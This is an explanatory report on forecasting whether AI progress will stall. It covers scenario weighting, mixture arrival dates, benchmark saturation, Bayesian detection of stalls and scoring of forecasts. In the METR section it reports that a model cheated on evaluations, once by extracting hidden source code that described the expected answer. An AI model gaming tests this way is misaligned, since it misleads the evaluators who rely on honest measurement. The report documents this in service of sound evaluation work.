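None of the three publishers assigns probabilities to its scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues argue that the uncertainty is too great, and the nine experts they interviewed had little confidence in their own predictions. CFG considered giving likelihoods but preferred that readers think about each future and the decisions that lead to it. Estimating likelihoods was outside the scope of the Government Office for Science's work.

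There is also a technical obstacle, since probabilities add up to 100% only if the scenarios cover every outcome and never overlap. The OECD's four scenarios don't cover every outcome, and the Government Office for Science says the real future will combine elements of all five of its scenarios.

Whether a stall scenario needs a probability depends on how it will be used. A department that wants a law to work in every plausible future can test it against each one without knowing how likely they are. Spending decisions do require probabilities. Suppose a government can pay £10 million for the right to cancel a data centre contract, and cancelling would save £50 million if AI stalls. The option is worth buying if the chance of a stall is above 20%. Calling a stall "plausible" doesn't help the government decide, because the word could mean 3% or 40%.

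The number of stall scenarios in a set doesn't show how likely a stall is unless the scenarios were chosen to be equally likely. Readers who aren't given probabilities tend to supply their own, however, and may base them on that number. One in four of the OECD's scenarios is a stall, and two in five of the British ones are slowdowns, but neither set was chosen to be equally likely. More than 70 experts took part in developing the first British set in 2023. Five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 32 combinations, of which 13 made the shortlist, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. CFG began with nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations, and left out one group "not because it is unlikely" but because its alternatives mattered more for policy.

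Hobbs and colleagues gathered some evidence about how likely the scenarios are and could have made more use of it. The experts' expectations for 2030 mostly matched the scenarios in which progress slows or continues, and only some experts considered a stall plausible. This roughly ranks the scenarios and puts the stall well below 25%. However, the interviews were a poor way to measure likelihood, because the interviewers asked how capable AI would become and what it would still be unable to do, but never asked for a probability.

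The Forecasting Research Institute describes slow, moderate and rapid progress and asks a panel of experts to divide their probability among the three. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), expert surveys suffer from framing effects, selection bias and anchoring, in which people stay close to the first number they see. Asking the same panel repeatedly reduces some of these problems, because it shows whether a shift in the results comes from individuals changing their minds or from different people answering. It can't correct for a panel that was unrepresentative from the start.

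A panel's probability of slow progress needs two adjustments before it can be used as the probability of a stall. It includes cases where progress continues slowly, so a stall can account for only part of it. If experts gave slow progress 30% and a third of that was for a complete stop, the chance of a stall would be 10%. The institute's experts have also tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks, so their figure for slow progress may be somewhat high.

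Even so, a rough elicited probability is better than none for deciding how much to spend. Other people can challenge, update and eventually score a probability, which they can't do with the word "plausible".

### What a mixture does to an arrival date

Once the scenarios have weights, the forecaster can combine them into one forecast. The quantity to average is the probability that a milestone has arrived by a given date:

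P(arrived by t) = w₁P₁(t) + w₂P₂(t) + w₃P₃(t)

The w's are the scenario weights, which add up to 1, and each P is the probability within one scenario. Averaging the arrival dates doesn't work, because a permanent stall has no arrival date.

One possible milestone is a time horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of work. Reaching it from 12 hours in February 2026 would take 7.4 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, AI reaches the milestone in July 2028. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 30% longer than the one before, as in the OECD's slowdown scenario, AI reaches it in September 2032, while in a stall AI never reaches it.

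Each of these dates is uncertain even if its scenario is right. Suppose the wait in the first two scenarios is lognormally distributed, with an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.6 of the central estimate. The table compares the trend alone with two mixtures. The lighter mixture gives 70% to the trend, 20% to the slowdown and 10% to the stall, and the heavier one gives them 45%, 30% and 25%. These weights are illustrative.

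| | Trend only | Lighter mixture | Heavier mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived by end of 2028 | 68% | 48% | 31% |
| Arrived by end of 2030 | 97% | 72% | 50% |
| Arrived by end of 2035 | Almost 100% | 87% | 71% |
| Median | July 2028 | February 2029 | End of 2030 |
| 80th percentile | June 2029 | October 2032 | Never |
| 90th percentile | January 2030 | Never | Never |

In the lighter mixture, the median moves by only seven months, but the 80th percentile moves by more than three years, and the chance that the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2030 rises from 3% to 28%. That rise matters a great deal to anyone who has borrowed money expecting the milestone by then. A forecaster who publishes only the median would make the stall look almost irrelevant.

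The median date is fairly stable while the trend has most of the weight. Once the trend has less than half, the median depends partly on the slower arrivals and moves quickly. It moves by almost two years between the lighter mixture and the heavier one. If the stall alone had more than half the weight, there would be no median date.

Some forecasters leave out the "never" entries and give a median that assumes the milestone arrives. In the heavier mixture, that would remove a quarter of the probability and move the median from the end of 2030 to about the middle of 2029. The conditional date is legitimate, but it should be reported with the probability of arrival, or readers will mistake it for the whole forecast.

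Whether the milestone is never reached also depends on how the writer defined the stall. If progress resumes after three years, as it might after a funding crash or a temporary ban, the milestone arrives late. If the stall begins in 2027, lasts three years and gives way to growth at the old pace, the central arrival date would be July 2031, earlier than in the slowdown. A temporary halt can therefore delay a distant milestone less than slower growth that nobody would describe as a stall.

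## Telling a stall from a pause or a saturated test

Forecasters can check a stall scenario only against measurements, which often stop rising while AI keeps improving. Before treating a flat stretch as evidence of a stall, they have to rule out that the test has problems or that companies have held back models.

### A suite with too few long tasks

METR's older task suite reached its limit in the first half of 2026. The Decoder reports that only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR called readings in that range "unstable and less meaningful". The suite has no task longer than 30 hours. The lengths of its long tasks are also uncertain, because METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

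METR (2026) encountered a second problem, cheating, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
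|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The result under the standard rule is compatible with both a stall and a four-month doubling time. It puts Sol's horizon slightly below the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, but the interval also includes the 24 hours that doubling time predicts. METR relied partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. That is reasonable for a safety assessment, but a forecaster can't cite the conclusion as evidence about the trend.

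A better model can get a shorter measured horizon. METR (2026) took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, and the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently. Without them, the curve dropped more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out the suite's public tasks also cut the estimate, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

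Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artifact. If the 12-hour figure was too high, an accurate measurement of a somewhat better model later could show no gain.

Some flat stretches may just be gaps in testing. METR warns against treating its tracker as a complete record of the most capable models, and the tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a measured horizon. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November should help, but changing the task suite can itself change the measured trend. METR's previous change, in January 2026, shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

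### Ceilings, floors and faulty tasks

On the logistic scale behind the ECI, going from 90% to 95% on a benchmark takes as much extra capability as going from 50% to 68%, so a forecaster who plots raw percentages will see a slowdown even when capability is growing steadily.

Faulty tasks lower the highest score a model can get on a benchmark. If the answer key is wrong for 8% of the questions, a perfect model scores about 92%, and several strong models in a row scoring 91% or 92% will look like a plateau. The best check is to read the questions that every leading model gets wrong. If the models all give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key may well be wrong.

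A model's score also depends on the software around it. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently models learn unfamiliar puzzle environments, but 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral setup, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A later model could improve on the first score by at most 0.1 points and the second by about 37. Comparing a later model's score in the neutral setup with Astra's 99.9% could make an improvement look like a decline.

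A test can also be too hard to show progress. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. A count of useful designs could stay at zero through several generations of better models and then rise suddenly.

The most informative tests are those that models can partly solve. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes a benchmark covering fields such as chip design, law and biology, on which the best model scored 12%. On MirrorCode, where models rebuild real programs from scratch, the best score was 56% in July, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI had also just added seven benchmarks to the ECI. Such additions keep the index from saturating, but they can also change old scores.

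### Models that outsiders can't see

Public scores also stop rising when companies stop releasing better models. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and no public index records what a withheld model can do. A pause in training has the same effect on public scores some months later.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best view so far of progress inside a company. METR examined both public and unreleased models and estimated that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, with no other change of pace, could explain the public models' results, but that the unreleased models' results rule this out.

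dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart several ways and found that a jump followed by a moderately steeper slope, 1.63 times the old one, also fits quite well. The choice matters for detecting a stall. If part of the gain was a one-off jump, a trend line drawn through it is too steep, and ordinary progress afterwards will fall below the line.

When companies are releasing models as usual, their unreleased models are probably only slightly ahead of public ones. Two unreleased models scored 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models of the same date, which dprkay equates to about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. But if a company stops releasing models while its research continues, this gap grows every month.

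Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much". OpenAI publishes a more specific internal measure, its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours, which rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. OpenAI could keep updating this measure during a halt in releases, but it both makes the estimates and decides whether to publish them.

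### Twenty-six weeks without a new leader

If a forecaster has ruled out a fault in the test and still sees no improvement, the next step is to work out how surprising this would be if the old trend had continued. A useful starting point is the Epoch AI data in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The top place on the ECI has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model held it for about seven weeks.

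If a new leader is equally likely to appear in any week, the chance of waiting w weeks without one is

2^(−w/7)

For 26 weeks, that is about 8%. In a complete stall, no new leader ever appears, so the chance is 100%. A forecaster who thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of a stall can combine these figures with Bayes' rule:

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.076) = 0.59

The probability of a stall rises from 10% to 59%. The table shows how much this depends on the starting probability and the length of the wait.

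| Prior chance of a stall | After 13 weeks | After 26 weeks | After 39 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 41% | 71% |
| 10% | 29% | 59% | 84% |
| 20% | 48% | 77% | 92% |

The least obvious assumption in the calculation is that the 10% is the chance that a stall had already begun when the last leader appeared. Many forecasters would instead mean a 10% chance of a stall starting in any given year. The probability of a stall after 26 weeks would then be only about 21%, because a stall was unlikely to begin in this particular gap. Even without a stall, the old trend would produce about two gaps of 26 weeks or more in five years, on average.

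The assumption of a constant weekly chance is also only approximate. It implies that four or five of the 17 new leaders should have stayed on top for more than three months, but only OpenAI's o1 did. The real gaps have been more regular, which makes a gap of 26 weeks even less likely than 8%. But GPT-4 led for about a year just before this period, and progress then resumed. How often a new leader appears depends partly on how many companies compete and how often they release models, and either can change while capability keeps growing at the same pace.

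Finally, the calculation includes only two explanations, a continuing trend and a stall. If the forecaster also gives a 10% prior to companies pausing or withholding models for at least 26 weeks, 80% is left for the trend. After 26 weeks without a new leader, the stall and the pause each have a probability of 38%, and the trend has 23%. Waiting longer would lower the trend's probability but would not help distinguish a stall from a pause.

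Other evidence can distinguish a stall from a pause or a saturated test. If OpenAI's internal success rates kept rising during those weeks, and the forecaster thinks this is four times as likely when research is progressing as when it has stalled, the chance of a stall falls from 38% to 13%. Internal scores might also be flat during a training pause, so the forecaster would have to rely on company announcements and on whether progress resumes once training does.

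### New records with small gains

Counting new leaders can also miss a severe slowdown. If the index rises 14 points a year and a new leader appears every seven weeks, each leader beats the previous one by about 1.9 points on average. If the gains shrank to 0.2 points but new leaders kept arriving at the same rate, there would be 11 of them in eighteen months and the index would rise by only 2.2 points. That would be a stall under the definition proposed earlier, less than three points in eighteen months, even though the count of new leaders would look normal.

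Some of those leaders wouldn't be better than the models they replaced. If companies released fifty models with the same capability as the current leader, and each score had its own random error, three or four would set a new record by luck. METR similarly says it makes little sense to care whether a model's time horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

Measuring the size of the gain over a fixed period works better. The old trend predicts a gain of seven points in 26 weeks, and the error in the difference between two ECI scores is typically about 2.5 points if the two scores' errors are independent. A measured gain of one point would then be about 15 times as likely in a stall as on the old trend, but only 1.5 times as likely in a stall as in a slowdown to half the old pace. Half a year of scores can therefore cast serious doubt on the old trend, though that is much too short a period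 to tell a stall from a slowdown.

### Scoring the forecast

Forecasters who state probabilities can be scored once the outcome is known. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The last column of the table assumes the true chance of a stall is 10%.

| Stated chance of a stall | Score if no stall | Score if a stall | Average score |
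|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the true chance is q, a forecaster who states p scores worse on average by (p − q)² than one who states q, so forecasters have an incentive to state the chance they believe. The incentive is small here, because someone who ignores stalls entirely averages 0.10, hardly worse than the ideal 0.09. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, suits rare events better because it gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who said 0% and turns out to be wrong.

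One outcome is weak evidence of whose forecast was better. If there is no stall, a forecaster who said 0% scores better than one who said 10%, even if 10% was the better estimate. If the true chance is 10%, it would take about 36 independent forecasts for the scoring advantage of saying 10% rather than 30% to reach twice its random error. Nobody will have 36 independent forecasts of AI stalls to score, so forecasters should break a scenario into smaller questions on topics such as chip sales, several benchmarks and revenue. Those questions are correlated, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would.

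Forecasts of when something will happen can be scored at fixed dates, even if they give some probability to "never". In the earlier example of a 2,000-hour time horizon, plain extrapolation gave a 68% chance of arrival by the end of 2028 and 97% by the end of 2030. The lighter mixture, with 10% on a stall, gave 48% and 72%. If the milestone arrives before the end of 2028, the extrapolation's average Brier score over the two dates is 0.05 and the mixture's is 0.17, where lower is better. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, the averages are 0.70 and 0.37. The mixture's disadvantage after an early arrival is therefore much smaller than its advantage after a long delay.

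We can't calculate a Brier score for a scenario without probabilities, but we can still check its dates, levels and causes, as with the ceiling in the OECD's stall scenario. *METR Time Horizons* included one path on which horizons, which were doubling every three and a half months at the time, returned to doubling every seven months by the end of 2026. That is specific enough to test, though not by the end of 2026. After six months, horizons growing at the two rates would differ by a factor of only 1.8, which is within the usual error of one measurement. After a year, they would differ by a factor of 3.3.

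### How climate researchers check their scenarios

Climate researchers have compared scenarios with outcomes for much longer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has used successive sets of emission scenarios since 1990, mostly without assigning them probabilities. *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions for IPCC reports* (Pedersen et al., 2021) compared four generations of these scenarios with carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry up to 2018. Global emissions had stayed fairly close to the middle scenarios in every set.

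Emissions in rich countries resembled those in sustainability scenarios, while emissions in the rest of the world were closer to those in rapid-growth scenarios. The global total therefore matched the scenarios partly because regional differences cancelled out. An AI scenario could likewise get the time horizon right by overestimating compute and underestimating algorithmic progress, and it would then predict poorly what happens when compute growth slows.

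How well the IPCC's emissions scenarios fitted the data depended heavily on the date of the check. Raupach and colleagues (2007), in *Global and regional drivers of accelerating CO2 emissions*, found that emissions since 2000 had grown faster than in even the most fossil-intensive scenario. Emissions grew about 3% a year in that decade and about 1% a year in the next. Rejecting the middle scenarios in 2007 would have meant discarding those that later fitted best.

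The fiercest dispute has been about RCP8.5, a scenario its developers placed at the high end of futures without climate policy. But many studies used it as "business as usual", the future to expect if nothing changed. In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) objected that it required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. They thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming, compared with about 5°C in RCP8.5.

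Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) replied in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* that total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of RCP8.5, and that this scenario was also the closest match for projections to 2050. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match to 2050 depended on high assumed emissions from land use, and that energy emissions were heading well below RCP8.5. Hausfather and Peters had the stronger argument, in part because the scenarios had barely diverged by 2020. Agreement over fifteen years was therefore weak evidence about 2100, for much the same reason that early data can't be used to distinguish an exponential from an S-curve. RCP8.5 remains useful for studying severe warming, even if no one expects the scenario to occur.

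Calling the high-emissions climate scenario RCP8.5 "business as usual" was enough to make people treat it as the expected case, even if they never assigned it a high probability. A chart of AI capability with one solid trend line and a few dotted alternatives could likewise lead readers to treat the solid line as the expected case, whichever path it follows.

### Indicators to fix in advance

A forecaster should put these choices in writing before the forecast period begins.

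- The top ECI score of any public model, judged against the three-point threshold, with both ends of the comparison taken from one edition.
- The 50% time horizon on METR's new suite, under each rule for cheating. It counts only while the suite has at least ten tasks longer than the best model's horizon.
- The best score on a test with room at both ends, such as GDPx or MirrorCode, always with the same surrounding software.
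- OpenAI's success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours, and anything comparable that Anthropic publishes.
- AI chip sales and developers' spending on compute, along with a dated record of training pauses and cancelled releases.
- The date of the final judgment, who will make it, and which measure replaces a test that saturates before then.
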